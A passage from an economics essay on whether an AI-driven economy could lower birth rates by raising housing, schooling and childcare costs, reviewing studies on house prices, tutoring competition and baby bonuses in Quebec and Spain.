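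Developers are also building new data centres farther from where most people live. According to Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?*, large ones due to open in 2027 are a median of 34 miles from a major city centre, 26 per cent farther than those of 2026. The typical large data centre in 2026 has 32 homes per square mile around it, compared with 116 in 2017. For now, data centres mostly occupy land that few families are trying to buy. They would compete with families more directly if cheap transport and the end of commuting led people to look for homes in the same places.

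## How far births respond to housing costs

Even if machines bid land away from families, births will fall only if couples respond to the higher cost of a home. Estimates of that response differ widely. The smallest imply that doubling housing costs would hardly affect the American fertility rate of about 1.6 children per woman, while the largest imply that it would lower the rate to about 1.0.

Comparing births in expensive and cheap places is a poor way to measure how housing costs affect them, because people choose where to live partly based on the family they want, which economists call sorting. Dettling and Kearney's working paper *House Prices and Birth Rates* (2011) describes a hypothetical couple who move to San Francisco because they expect few children and want city life, and another who move to Wichita, Kansas, to fill a big house with children. If such couples are typical, San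 Francisco will have high prices and few births even if housing costs don't affect anyone's family plans.

Following the same places over time removes much of the problem, but a boom that raises house prices usually raises pay and employment too, which also affect births. Some couples may only postpone births during a price spike and have the children a few years later. Rising prices also make some couples who own homes richer.

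### Owners gain and renters lose

Dettling and Kearney (2014), in *House prices and birth rates*, estimated the effects on owners and non-owners separately. American birth certificates don't record whether a mother owns her home, so they used ownership rates for groups of women instead. According to the working paper, they divided women in 163 metropolitan areas into six groups by age and ethnicity, and found what share of each group had owned their homes in 1990. They then compared how births changed after a rise in local house prices between groups with many owners and groups with few, to estimate how ownership mattered. The comparison covered the housing boom of 1997 to 2006 and controlled for each area's permanent features, its own trend, and local wages and unemployment.

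When house prices rose by 10,000 dollars, births rose by 5 per cent among homeowners and fell by 2.4 per cent among non-owners. At the average rate of home ownership, births rose by 0.8 per cent overall, so the housing boom probably raised American births, at least for a time.

On these figures, higher house prices raise births in any group where more than about a third of women own their homes. In 1990, 68 per cent of white women aged 30 to 44 owned their homes, so a 10,000-dollar rise in house prices would increase births in this group by about 2.6 per cent. Only 10 per cent of Black women in their twenties were owners, so the same rise would reduce their births by about 1.7 per cent.

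The gain to owners is also temporary, because people who bought before prices rose receive the windfall only once, and everyone who grows up afterwards starts without a home. If AI raised land prices permanently, the loss to non-owners would eventually outweigh the gain to owners, except where parents passed wealth to their children early enough to help.

Van Wijk and Feijten (2025), in *Rising House Prices, Falling Fertility?*, used records on everyone of childbearing age in the Netherlands from 2012 to 2023. Women became less likely to conceive where house prices rose more, partly because fewer young adults owned a home and partly because renters had fewer children. Owners had more children as prices rose, but only if they had bought more than three years earlier. Recent buyers had gained less wealth and probably had bigger mortgages.

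Many couples buy a home because they are planning a child, so Van Wijk and Feijten don't claim that buying causes couples to have children. But their overall result is the opposite of the American one. Dutch house prices have risen by more than 30 per cent relative to incomes since 2015, and most couples reaching their thirties had little chance to buy before that.

The size of the effect on non-owners is uncertain even within the American research. Economists usually express it as the price elasticity of births, the percentage change in births that follows a 1 per cent change in a price. An early version of Dettling and Kearney's study, summarised in NBER's *The Impact of the Real Estate Market on Fertility* (2012), found that births among non-owners fell by 1 per cent when house prices rose by 10 per cent, an elasticity of −0.1. The published version found a larger effect, a 2.4 per cent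 fall in births for a 10,000-dollar rise in house prices. For a home worth 200,000 dollars, that rise is 5 per cent, which implies an elasticity of nearly −0.5.

### Simulating cheaper rents

In *Build, Baby, Build*, Benjamin Couillard, an economist at the University of Toronto, estimates how many more children Americans would have had if rents had stayed at their 1990 level. He uses a structural model, a set of equations describing how households make decisions. Researchers fit such a model to real data and then use it to simulate conditions that never existed.

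To protect privacy, the Census Bureau withholds some details about which renters are parents. According to California YIMBY, a group that campaigns for more housing, Couillard first reconstructed a statistically accurate population of households from the available information.

Each adult in the model then makes several linked choices: whether to stay with their parents or set up a household, where to live, how big a home to take and whether to have children. Couillard prefers to call it a "living arrangement model", according to the University of Toronto Department of Economics. The adults plan ahead, so a couple might rent a third bedroom before having a second child. Because households choose a location and a family size together, the model can account for couples like those in San Francisco and Wichita.

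Next, Couillard had to find out how strongly households react to rent itself, which is difficult because expensive neighbourhoods are often attractive ones. He used an instrument, which is something that affects the choice of home only by changing rents. His instrument was nuisances, such as railway noise, in the surrounding towns but not in the neighbourhood itself. These nuisances drive people towards the neighbourhood, so its rents rise although nothing there has improved. Households that then avoid the neighbourhood are presumably reacting to the rent. Couillard calls this a "donut" instrument because it uses the ring around the neighbourhood and leaves out the centre.

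Large families were the most sensitive to higher rent. A family of six reacted about twice as strongly as a person living alone, who can move to a studio flat. Parents can't easily give up bedrooms, so a rent increase adds more to the cost of living with children than without them.

Finally, Couillard held people's preferences fixed, set rents back to their 1990 level and simulated the births that would have followed. About 13 million more children would have been born by 2020. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Housing costs and fertility* (2025) gives the main results:

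- Rising housing costs since 1990 led to 11 per cent fewer children.
- They account for 51 per cent of the fall in the total fertility rate between the 2000s and the 2010s.
- They reduced the proportion of young families in the 2010s by 7 percentage points.

According to the university, if rents had stayed flat, the gap between fertility in the 2010s and replacement level would have been 77 per cent smaller. A country with 1.8 children per woman, for example, would have had just over 2.0.

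These figures rest on strong assumptions, including that the railway noise affects households only through rents. If parents also avoided a quiet neighbourhood because their children would have to go to school in the noisy town next door, the model would overestimate how much they mind paying higher rents.

The step from housing choices to births also depends on the model. The noise shows how households of different sizes choose between homes, but not how many more babies are born when rents fall. Couillard infers that from how his simulated households weigh space, money and children. If couples who would like another bedroom for a baby often decide against the baby for other reasons, births would respond less than the model predicts.

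Even if rising housing costs account for 51 per cent of the decline in births, changes in priorities could also account for more than half. Couples who have come to care less about having children may be more easily put off by high rents. In that case, many of the missing births would have happened if either rents or priorities had stayed the same, so they count towards both causes.

Couillard also found that, for the same spending, subsidies for homes with three or more bedrooms produced 2.3 times as many births as subsidies for one-bedroom homes, which mostly helped single people to live alone. If robots made construction cheap and planners and developers used the savings to build towers of studio flats, average rents could fall without making it much easier to house a second child.

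### Getting a home at all

A couple may be able to afford the monthly payments on a home but not the deposit. The best evidence on what happens when such people get a home comes from Brazil, where more than a million people belong to housing savings clubs called *consórcios*. Every member pays the same monthly instalment, adjusted for inflation, until the club closes. Each month the club uses the pooled money to give some members enough credit to buy a home. It chooses some of them at random, using the national lottery numbers, and others by auction.

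In *Housing and Fertility*, van Doornik, Fazio and colleagues (2025) studied 153,155 members of home-buying clubs over 18 years. The clubs use lotteries and auctions to decide who gets a home first. Winners and losers in the same club keep paying the same instalments, so the lottery changes when members get a home but not what they pay the club for it. Members who bid in the auctions might be richer or more eager to start a family, which could distort the comparison. Van Doornik and colleagues therefore simulated who would have won if the clubs had held only lotteries, and used these results to predict the real wins.

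Across all ages, winning raised the number of children by about 3 per cent. The increase was 33 per cent among members aged 20 to 25 and zero among those over 40. Members who received a home at 20 had twice as many children over their lives as those who waited until 30, so winning early increased total births as well as any effect it had on their timing.

The doubling is less dramatic in absolute terms. The 2024 version of *Housing and Fertility* by van Doornik, Fazio and colleagues reports that each extra year of waiting reduced the number of children a 20-year-old had by about 0.022, or 0.22 over ten years. That is half of a member's children only if members average about 0.44, far below Brazil's 2010 fertility rate of 1.9. Either people who join these clubs have very small families, or the official records miss many of their children. Still, 0.22 is large compared with the 0.06 children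 that a cash prize of 5 million Taiwan dollars added in the study by Tsai and colleagues.

Saving on rent doesn't seem to explain the result. Van Doornik and colleagues checked payment records and found that the result did not differ significantly between members who had been renting and those who had not. Winners also could not borrow against their new homes, because the club held a claim on the property until they had paid in full. Births rose more among people from areas with crowded or poor-quality housing, and winners tended to move to places with less crime. In an industry survey of members aged 20 to 35, 43 per cent had been living with their parents before they bought.

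The economist Isaac Hacamo found the design convincing in a conference review, *Discussion of "Housing and Fertility"* (Hacamo, 2025), but raised two doubts. The first is that people who join a *consórcio* may be unusually keen to own a home. The second is that 60 to 70 per cent of members get their credit by bidding, so some late winners may have fewer children because they spent too much trying to buy early. The first doubt limits the result to people who want to own a home but can't. Many young couples in an AI economy might be in that position, but a couple happily renting a large flat would not.

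A larger example comes from the United States. *Arrival of First Long-term Mortgages Helped Fuel Baby Boom*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, reports that a deposit could be almost half the price of a house before the federal government began to insure mortgages in 1934. The Federal Housing Administration, and from 1944 a similar programme for veterans, let families buy with a small deposit and repay over decades.

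In *Did the Modern Mortgage Set the Stage for the U.S. Baby Boom?*, Dettling and Kearney (2025) compared births across states and years in which lenders issued different numbers of modern mortgages. Families planning children might have sought out these loans, so the comparison used only differences caused by lenders' willingness and ability to offer them. Every 1,000 extra mortgages led to about 309 extra births the following year, according to the University of Maryland's *The modern mortgage set the stage for the US baby boom*. That adds up to 3 million births between 1935 and 1957, roughly a tenth of the excess births in the baby boom. Births to nonwhite women did not increase, which fits the well-documented racial discrimination in the mortgage programmes.

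In the revised version of the paper, *Can Housing Policy Raise Birth Rates?* (Dettling and Kearney, 2025), the loans also led people to buy homes, marry and have their first child earlier, and to have more children in total. Angelova and D'Amico studied the same reforms by comparing cities. In cities where mortgage rates had been highest beforehand, home ownership and house prices later grew faster. Young households there had more children despite the rising prices, because more couples could borrow.

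Borrowing could become a problem in an AI economy before land prices do. A bank that lends to a couple aged 28 relies on about thirty years of their wages. If neither the bank nor the couple could tell whether their jobs would exist in ten years, the bank might again ask for a large deposit, and couples without family money would be unable to buy a home even at today's prices.

### When a home buys a marriage and a school place

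House prices can also affect people who already have somewhere to live. In 2016, China's biggest cities restricted home purchases to discourage speculation, and investors moved their money to nearby prefectures (cities and their surrounding countryside) without such rules. House prices there rose about 12 per cent more than in prefectures farther away, although nothing else about their economies had changed. In *The Effect of House Prices on Fertility*, Liu and Zhang (2024) used this unintended rise to measure how births respond to house prices.

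Liu and Zhang estimate that a 10 per cent rise in urban house prices reduced annual births by 0.88 per 1,000 people. China's birth rate had been about 13 per 1,000, so the elasticity of births with respect to house prices is roughly −0.7. The shock they studied accounted for about a tenth of the fall in Chinese births in the years that followed. The affected prefectures had been growing faster than the others, but the result held when they compared similar prefectures and allowed for different trends.

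The clear decline in births was among rural people who owned a house in their village but none in town. Villages allocate land for housing according to family size, so their own housing had not become more expensive. Liu and Zhang think these people wanted an urban home for the advantages that come with it. In one survey, 83 per cent of rural respondents said that young people from their area needed to buy an urban home to marry, but only 17 per cent of the rural people in Liu and Zhang's data owned one. Urban homes also often give children access to better state schools. Births fell most where men outnumbered women, which makes it harder for men to find wives, and where village schools were far away.

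Where couples are expected to own a suitable home before they marry, the price of that home matters most, and more floor space elsewhere is a poor substitute. Cheap robot-built houses in the countryside would therefore do little for these couples. The elasticity found in China may not apply to countries where renters marry freely and school places don't depend on owning property.

### From percentages to a fertility rate of 1.0

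Estimates over longer periods show smaller effects. Štandard's *How property prices affect fertility* describes work by Wenchao Li that covers up to 14 rich countries over a century. Li finds that a 10 per cent rise in house prices reduces births by 0.01 to 0.03 per woman. At two children per woman, that is an elasticity between −0.05 and −0.15. This estimate averages owners and renters, so the effect on renters is probably larger.

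Suppose that one elasticity, *e*, applies at every level of housing costs. Then

new fertility rate = old fertility rate × (rise in housing costs relative to income)^e

where a doubling counts as 2. For fertility to fall from 1.6 to 1.0, housing costs relative to income must rise by a factor of 1.6^(1/0.1), or about 110, if the elasticity is −0.1. If it is −0.3, they must rise by a factor of 1.6^(1/0.3), or about five. Which of these is closer to the truth decides whether expensive housing could empty a country or only trim its birth rate.

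But there is no good reason to expect the elasticity to stay the same. In the simple version of Becker's model, in which couples devote a fixed share of their means to children, the elasticity equals housing's share of the full price of a child. If housing is a tenth of that price, a 1 per cent rise in housing costs makes a child 0.1 per cent more expensive and lowers births by about 0.1 per cent. As housing costs rise, they become a larger share of the price, so each further 1 per cent rise lowers births by more. The table compares a constant elasticity with one that rises in this way.

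| Elasticity at the start | Fertility after housing costs double, constant elasticity | Rise that takes fertility from 1.6 to 1.0, constant elasticity | The same rise in Becker's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.5 | 110-fold | 7-fold |
| −0.3 | 1.3 | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| −0.5 | 1.1 | 2.6-fold | 2.2-fold |
| −0.7 | 1.0 | 2-fold | 1.9-fold |

The two columns on the right nearly agree when the elasticity is high, but with an elasticity of −0.1 one is almost sixteen times the other. A study of ordinary price changes could not distinguish between them, because at that elasticity both imply that a 10 per cent rise in housing costs reduces births by about 1 per cent.

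A family's budget also limits how much more it can spend on housing. A family that spends a quarter of its income on housing would spend all of it after a fourfold rise, if it kept the same home. It could not pay for a fivefold or 110-fold increase, and would have to move somewhere smaller or worse. Past a certain point, births depend on whether couples will raise children in the homes they can still afford.

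Many couples seem to have a minimum housing requirement for having children. Gallo and Vignoli report that many in Italy still see buying a home as a necessary step before starting a family. To illustrate the effect of such a threshold, suppose 100 couples have incomes spread evenly between 40,000 and 140,000 dollars a year. Each will have two children if a family home costs no more than 30 per cent of their income, and none otherwise. The home initially costs 10,500 dollars a year.

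| Yearly cost of a family home | Income needed | Couples who have children |
|---|---|---|
| 10,500 dollars | 35,000 dollars | 100 |
| 11,550 dollars (10 per cent more) | 38,500 dollars | 100 |
| 21,000 dollars (twice as much) | 70,000 dollars | 70 |
| 31,500 dollars (three times as much) | 105,000 dollars | 35 |
| 42,000 dollars (four times as much) | 140,000 dollars | 0 |

In this example, a 10 per cent rise in housing costs would have no effect on births, but a fourfold rise would end them completely. An economist who measured only the smaller rise would find an elasticity of zero and might conclude that housing costs don't matter. Real couples differ in what they insist on, so births would fall more gradually. The example still shows why weak responses to past price changes don't rule out a strong response to much larger ones.

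Couples might also accept less space. Parents in crowded cities have often raised several children in two rooms, and if everyone's home shrank over fifty years, a shared bedroom might come to seem normal again. Governments could make large homes cheaper, or children could inherit earlier. Any of these changes would weaken the effect of housing costs on births, and a slow rise in land prices would leave more time for them than the sudden booms economists have studied.

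Most of the estimates also come from places that became expensive while others nearby did not. When couples leave an expensive city and have a child elsewhere, births fall in the city but not in the country as a whole, so local studies can exaggerate the national effect. They can also understate how much births would fall if costs rose everywhere. A couple who can't afford San Francisco can move to San Antonio, where rents are falling, but they would have nowhere cheaper to go if AI-driven demand raised the price of usable land everywhere.

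## Schooling and childcare: future costs and their effect on births

A couple who move somewhere with cheaper homes still have to look after their child and pay for its education. Those costs could rise even if AI made most other things cheaper, because care and teaching take many hours of human work, which becomes more expensive relative to machine-made goods. Schooling is also partly a contest, in which parents spend more because other parents do.

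### When human work becomes the expensive part

In the 1960s, the American economist William Baumol pointed out that some services become more expensive as productivity rises elsewhere, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. Suppose one nursery worker can look after four toddlers, and inventions allow factory workers to produce ten times as much. If factory wages also rise tenfold, nurseries have to pay about ten times as much to keep their staff, although each worker still looks after four children. A nursery place then costs about ten times as much as before relative to factory goods such as phones or shirts.

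Childcare still takes the same share of a parent's pay. Leaving aside rent and other overheads, each family still pays a quarter of a nursery worker's wage, and parents' wages have risen as fast as the worker's. Cost disease therefore prices families out of childcare only if their incomes fall behind the wages of the people they hire.

Families living on government transfers would be more exposed to rising school and childcare costs. A government might raise payments in line with average consumer prices, which would hardly rise if machines made most goods. If the owners of AI companies competed to hire the best teachers and nannies, pay for teaching and childcare could grow much faster than the transfers. But people who lost other jobs to machines might also look for work in care, which would push pay down.

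### Parents who compare their children

A positional good is one that people value for how it compares with what others have. A place at a selective university is an example, because the number of places doesn't grow when every applicant studies harder. Parents who pay for extra lessons may improve their own child's chance of getting a place, but this lowers other children's chances, and those children's parents may respond by paying for lessons too.

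In South Korea, about three quarters of schoolchildren take private lessons outside school, often at evening institutes called *hagwons*. *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (Kim, Tertilt and Yum, 2023) links this spending to the country's low birth rate. Families in the paper's data spend an average of 9.2 per cent of their income on each child's education. Among couples in which the woman was born between 1970 and 1975, the poorest fifth had 1.80 children on average and the richest fifth had 2.03.

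Kim and colleagues tested whether families copy each other's spending by using curfews that stopped *hagwons* from teaching after 10 or 11 pm. Provinces introduced the curfews at different times, and they mainly affected richer families, whose children were more likely to stay late. When the richest 15 per cent of families cut their spending by 10 per cent, families in the poorer half cut theirs by about half a percentage point of their household budget, from an average of about 6 per cent, which is a large response given that the curfews hardly affected them directly. But when Kim and colleagues account for nationwide changes in each year, the estimate becomes too imprecise to rule out chance.

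They then built a model in which the satisfaction parents get from each child's education depends on

log(h − χ × H)

where *h* is the child's skill, *H* is the average skill of the top 15 per cent of children, and χ measures how much parents care about the comparison. Fitted to Korean data, χ is 0.078. Suppose that *H* is 10 and a poorer family's child has a skill of 3. The number inside the brackets is then 2.22 instead of 3, which makes a little extra skill worth 35 per cent more to the parents than it would be without any comparison. For a child whose skill is 10, the increase is only 8 per cent. The comparison therefore pushes poorer parents hardest to spend more on each child, and the more each child costs, the fewer they have.

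When Kim and colleagues remove the comparison from the model, completed fertility rises by 28 per cent, from 1.92 to 2.45 children. In the poorest fifth of families, childlessness falls from 5.2 to 0.2 per cent, and education spending per child falls from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent of income.

Governments can't simply stop parents from comparing their children with others, so Kim and colleagues also tested cash payments for children and taxes on private education. They repeated the tests in a second version of the model, in which parents want their child to get into college and places are limited.

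| Policy | Children per woman if parents compare children's skills | Children per woman if parents compete for college places |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.92 | 1.90 |
| 35 dollars a month for each child | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| 70 dollars a month for each child | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| 10 per cent tax on private education | 1.97 | 1.89 |
| 20 per cent tax on private education | 2.01 | 1.88 |
| Mix that is best for today's parents | 2.12 | 2.12 |

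The tax works only if parents care about comparison for its own sake. If they want a college place instead, the tax makes the contest less intense but lessons more expensive, and the two effects roughly cancel out. In the first case, the best mix is a 22 per cent tax and a payment of 61 dollars a month per child, which cuts education spending by 39 per cent. Later generations in the model end up with fewer skills and lower incomes, because it treats all education as useful. The loss would be smaller if many lessons teach only exam technique.

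Kim and colleagues studied women who ended up with about 1.9 children each, but South Korea's total fertility rate was 0.80 in 2025. If removing the comparison had the same proportional effect today, the rate would rise to only about 1.0. The competition may have intensified since those women had their children, but on this estimate it explains a small part of the gap between South Korea's fertility rate and the replacement rate.

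### How comparison magnifies other changes

Mahler, Tertilt and Yum (2025), in *Policy Concerns in an Era of Low Fertility*, extend the argument to other rich countries. In their simplest model, all parents are alike and invest time in their children instead of money. If a child's skill depends entirely on that time, the number of children is

n = (a − b ÷ (1 − χ)) ÷ (t × (1 + a))

Here *a* is the weight parents put on the number of children, *b* is the weight they put on each child's skill, and *t* is the share of their time that each child takes up regardless of how ambitious the parents are. The table uses invented values, with *a* = 1 and *t* = 1/7.

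| Strength of comparison (χ) | Children if *b* is 0.3 | Children if *b* is 0.4 | Children if *b* is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Without comparison, raising *b* from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers fertility by a third of a child. With strong comparison, it lowers fertility by nearly 0.6 of a child, because all parents invest more and each then has to keep up with the rest. Comparison also enlarges the rise in fertility when *b* falls. If AI convinced parents that only an outstanding education would give a child good prospects, comparison would therefore deepen the fall in births. If AI made education matter less, comparison would strengthen the recovery.

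Mahler and colleagues also consider what happens if only high earners' pay rises. High earners spend more on each child, and poorer parents who look up to them do the same and have fewer children, although their own income hasn't changed. Inequality alone could therefore lower births in an AI economy. A family could have the same wage, rent and school fees as before and still feel that a second child had become unaffordable, because AI shareholders had raised the standard by spending more on their own children.

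The evidence outside East Asia is suggestive at best. Between 2007 and 2019, birth rates fell by about an extra 3 per cent in American states where college acceptance rates fell by an extra 10 per cent. Birth rates are also lower in American counties where poorer people have more well-off Facebook friends, which Mahler and colleagues treat as a sign of stronger comparison between children. But these counties may also offer women better careers, which could reduce births without any such comparison. Across rich countries, hours of lessons outside school have no clear relationship with fertility levels, although fertility fell more after 2012 in countries with more of these lessons.

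### What happened when China restricted tutoring

In July 2021, the Chinese government tried to reduce competition in education directly. It barred companies from tutoring children in grades 1 to 9 in school subjects for profit, banned such lessons at weekends, in holidays and after 8.30 pm, and limited homework. CGTN (2021), a Chinese state broadcaster, presented the crackdown alongside plans to reduce the cost of having, raising and educating children. Within a year, the number of registered tutoring institutions had fallen by more than 90 per cent.

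Families, however, spent more on tutoring when cities enforced the rules more strictly, according to *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers surveyed about 10,000 mothers in late 2023 about each year since 2019. They measured each city's enforcement by counting official documents and news articles about it, then compared changes for the same children under stricter and looser enforcement. Stricter enforcement led more children to have private tutoring, mainly in individual lessons instead of large classes, and parents spent more time helping with schoolwork.

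The poorest quarter of families did not increase their spending, and their children's results got worse. Mothers in these families spent much more time on homework and did more paid work. These families seem the least likely to find a second child easier to afford under the rules.

A second survey, reported in Caixin Global's *Policies to Level Education Playing Field Backfire, Study Finds* (2024), found that fewer children overall had academic tutoring outside school, while rich families kept using expensive underground services. The two surveys may differ on participation partly because Liu and colleagues also counted lessons in art, music and sport, which the rules allowed, and relied on mothers' memories of spending up to four years earlier. Both surveys nevertheless suggest that the rules widened the gap between rich and poor.

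China's births did not recover, but the restrictions failed to make schooling reliably cheaper, so this doesn't show that cheaper schooling has no effect on births. The pandemic also disrupted family life during this period, and none of these surveys isolates the restrictions' effect on births. Even a successful ban's effect might have been hard to see in the national figures. In the Korean model, a 20 per cent tax that cuts education spending by a third raises births by about 5 per cent, while China's births fell by 17 per cent in 2025 alone. Hannusch and Yum describe a model by Ho and Wang in which a tutoring ban and a cap on education costs raise fertility, but the ban in that model works, so the result is a poor guide to a ban that parents evade.

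Comparisons between Chinese families suggest that local educational competition has a modest effect on family size. Lu, Wei and Fan (2026), in *Educational competition and reduced family size in China*, counted tutoring centres near schools before the restrictions. Students with at least one centre within 800 metres of their school had four fewer younger siblings per 100 students than similar students elsewhere. The difference was clearest among low- and middle-income families. The true effect could be smaller, because parents who care most about education may have both chosen schools near tutoring centres and wanted small families. It could also be larger, because families far from any tutoring centre face the same national exams.

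VoxChina's *Why Lifting Birth Quotas Cannot Reverse Fertility Decline* also links a high density of tutoring firms to a lower desired number of children. This link is weaker than the one with past fertility decline, where a typical difference in the size of the decline corresponds to a difference of only about 0.05 in the number of children desired. But schooling is a heavy burden for poorer households. SCCEI's *The High Cost of Education in China* reports that lower-income households spend 56.8 per cent of their income on their children's education, compared with 10.6 per cent among higher-income households.

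### Cheaper childcare

Parents compete less over childcare than over tutoring. If one family pays less for a nursery place, other families don't usually have to spend more to keep up, so a fall in the price of childcare should raise births more than a fall in the price of tutoring. In a review, Mahler and colleagues report that childcare subsidies and public nurseries typically raise births somewhat more than cash payments, which have a positive but modest effect. This is indirect evidence about prices, because a new public nursery offers parents a place they may not have been able to find before, as well as a lower fee.

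Childcare might raise births more than cash does, partly because it helps the parent who would otherwise do most of the caring. Hannusch and Yum set out a model by Doepke and Kindermann in which a couple have a child only if both partners expect to gain. In a simplified example, a child is worth 12 to each partner and costs 20 in total, so the couple would gain 4 between them. But if the mother bears 80 per cent of the cost, her share is 16, which is more than the child is worth to her, and she refuses unless she can trust the father to make up the difference. Childcare that saves her 5 would change her mind, while a payment of 5 to the father would not.

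Estimates of how births respond to the time it takes to raise a child differ by a factor of almost four. When Kim and colleagues cut that time by 4.3 per cent in their model, the amount that earlier research by Myong, Park and Yi attributed to Korean norms about mothers' duties, births rose by 2.9 per cent. In Myong, Park and Yi's own model, fitted to older women, births rise by 11.2 per cent when those norms disappear. If machines saved parents 28 per cent of that time, in line with the expert survey that Adserà cites, and births kept responding in proportion, births would rise by about 19 per cent on the lower estimate and 73 per cent on the higher one. Neither model was designed for so large a change, and the range mainly shows how little economists know about the effects of such a change.

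Hannusch and Yum review a theory that running water, electricity and washing machines helped cause the baby boom by cutting the time that housework and childcare took. Births fell again as these technologies became common and women's wages kept rising. If AI reduced both the work of raising children and the wages parents could earn elsewhere, a rise in births might not be followed by another fall. However, the baby boom has several other proposed explanations, including safer childbirth and the spread of modern mortgages, so household technology may have contributed much less than the theory implies.

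### If every child had a tutor

AI could make good tutoring almost free, and children might learn far more as a result. It is less certain that their parents would save money, because they can end up spending the savings on competing with other families. Mahler and colleagues show this with a model of college admissions in which preparation improves a child's application but teaches nothing useful. Parents pay for the preparation, and the same children get in as would have if nobody had prepared.

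When families compete for limited college places, their spending depends mainly on what a place is worth. Suppose that a place is worth 20,000 dollars to the family that only just wins one, and that tutoring costs 50 dollars an hour. The family will pay for up to 400 hours. If AI cuts the price to 5 dollars, the family can buy 4,000 hours for the same money, and so can its rivals. Total spending stays the same until children run out of time to study. Parents would then have to look for an advantage that AI can't supply to everyone, such as a famous human teacher or a home near the best school, and they could bid up land prices with the money saved on lessons.

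Early evidence from China fits this outcome better than it fits falling costs. Caixin Global's *From Cram Schools to Smart Tablets AI Fuels China's New Edtech Boom* (2026) cites an education research institute's finding that families' overall spending on education has not fallen since the tutoring restrictions. The money has moved from tutoring centres to home learning, often with tablets and AI software. Sales of educational devices to consumers doubled from 25.2 billion yuan in 2020 to 51.2 billion in 2023. Much of that growth came before capable AI tutors, and the restrictions pushed families towards devices, so the growth is weak evidence about what free tutoring would do elsewhere.

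Competition for admission could intensify if AI left only a few well-paid or respected positions for people. In the admissions model, a place worth twice as much justifies roughly twice the spending. Parents of a child born in 2026 also have to guess which qualifications will matter in the 2040s, and some may respond by paying for every advantage they can. Rising enrolment can add to the pressure. The share of young Hispanic Americans in college rose from 15.8 per cent in 1990 to nearly 40 per cent in 2016, and their birth rate fell sharply during the steepest part of that rise. Mahler and colleagues think competition may have contributed to the fall, but smartphones also spread and the economy went into recession in those years.

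Competition over admissions could also fade. In the admissions model, parents would stop paying for preparation if graduates earned no more than anyone else, and each child would cost less. But this might not happen quickly. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that the financial return to private education in South Korea is already low by international standards, yet most families there still pay for it. Parents who want their child to rank above others may keep competing after the jobs have gone, perhaps over music, sport or admission to the same universities.

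Governments can influence how much rank matters, and they are moving in different directions. In 2025, South Korea began to replace relative grades in high schools with broader, absolute ones, and the United Kingdom ended a tax exemption for private schools. The United States that year extended a tax break for education savings to cover tutoring and fees for standardised tests. Mahler and colleagues also suggest adding places at elite public universities or making selection partly random. A partial lottery would reduce the benefit of an extra hour of tutoring for every family, even if AI made tutoring free.

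## What pronatalist policies have achieved

Governments trying to raise births have mostly spent money on families, and few have changed how schools select pupils. Pronatalist policies, which are public measures to raise the number of births, include cash for new parents, paid leave, tax breaks, cheap loans and subsidised nurseries. OECD countries spend an average of 2.4 per cent of GDP on family benefits, according to figures cited in *Cash Transfers and Fertility* (González and Trommlerová, 2023). If such spending reliably raised births, a government could offset much of what AI might add to the cost of a home or a school.

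### Extra children or earlier ones

Parents may respond to a payment by having the same children sooner. Suppose a government offers a bonus for three years, and 1,000 couples who had planned a child for the fourth year have it in the third. Births rise by 1,000 in the third year and fall by 1,000 in the fourth, and no family ends up larger. A study covering only the first three years would overstate the bonus's effect by 1,000 children.

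Completed fertility would show whether a policy led people to have more children or only to have them sooner, but researchers can wait decades for it. Meanwhile, they look at who is having the additional babies. Women over 35 have little time left to shift births, so a rise in births among them probably means extra children. So does a rise in third births where most families stop at two. Shorter gaps between siblings suggest that parents are only having children sooner. Birth rates after a programme ends are also useful evidence, because they drop temporarily if parents had brought births forward.

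### Paying for births that would have happened anyway

A government can rarely tell which parents needed the money to go ahead, so it pays all of them. The cost per extra birth is therefore much higher than the payment itself:

cost per extra birth = total spending ÷ (births with the policy − births without it)

Suppose a country would have 1,000 births a year without a bonus, and a bonus of 10,000 dollars per birth raises that by 5 per cent. The government pays the bonus on all 1,050 births, which costs 10.5 million dollars, or 210,000 dollars for each of the 50 extra births. In general, a payment of *b* that raises births by a proportion *g* costs *b* × (1 + *g*) ÷ *g* per extra birth.

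A bigger bonus doesn't lower the cost of each extra birth. If doubling the bonus to 20,000 dollars also doubles the number of extra births to 100, the government pays for 1,100 births in total, and each extra birth costs 220,000 dollars. Paying only for third children can cost much less per extra birth, because fewer of those births would have happened anyway. Money paid for births that would have happened anyway still helps those families raise their children.

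### Cash for parents in Quebec, Spain and Israel

Quebec paid parents a bonus for every birth from 1988 to 1997. By 1992 the bonus was 500 Canadian dollars for a first child, 1,000 for a second, and 8,000, paid over five years, for a third or later child. *Quebec's Baby Bonus* (Milligan, 2002) reports that the province's total fertility rate was 0.29 below that of the rest of Canada in 1989 but only 0.04 below it in 1996. Between 1987 and 1993 the rate of third and later births rose by 35 per cent in Quebec and fell by 3 per cent elsewhere, while the rate of first births rose by 15 per cent in Quebec and 7 per cent elsewhere. The bonus was largest for third and later births, whereas a general revival of family life in Quebec would probably not have favoured them so strongly.

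Milligan estimated the extra births by assuming that, without the bonus, Quebec's fertility would have stayed as far below the rest of Canada's as before. On that assumption, parents would have had 643,356 children between 1989 and 1996. They actually had 736,424, or 14.5 per cent more. The programme cost about 1.4 billion Canadian dollars, or about 15,000 per extra birth. That is about eight times the average payment, because about 87 per cent of the births the province paid for would have happened anyway.

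Quebec's fertility gap with the rest of Canada had already begun to narrow slightly before the bonus could have affected births. If the gap would have kept narrowing anyway, the bonus produced fewer extra births than it appeared to, and each cost more. But Malak, Rahman and Yip later examined completed fertility in *Baby Bonus, anyone?* and found both permanent and temporary effects.

Raw birth counts can hide a policy's success when the number of young women is falling, or its failure when that number is growing. A Quebec minister called the province's bonus a "lamentable failure", and Quebec had about 85,000 births in both 1988 and 1996, but the number of women in their twenties fell by more than a fifth between those years.

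Spain's bonus is unusual because the government announced both its introduction and its withdrawal without warning. In July 2007 the prime minister announced a payment of 2,500 euros for every new baby, about one and a half months' average pay. In May 2010, during the economic crisis, he announced that the payment would end that December, although he had ruled this out a year earlier. González and Trommlerová used records of all Spanish births and abortions to check for changes when each announcement should have had an effect. A woman already pregnant could decide against an abortion within weeks, while a couple who decided to try for a baby would need at least nine months to have one.

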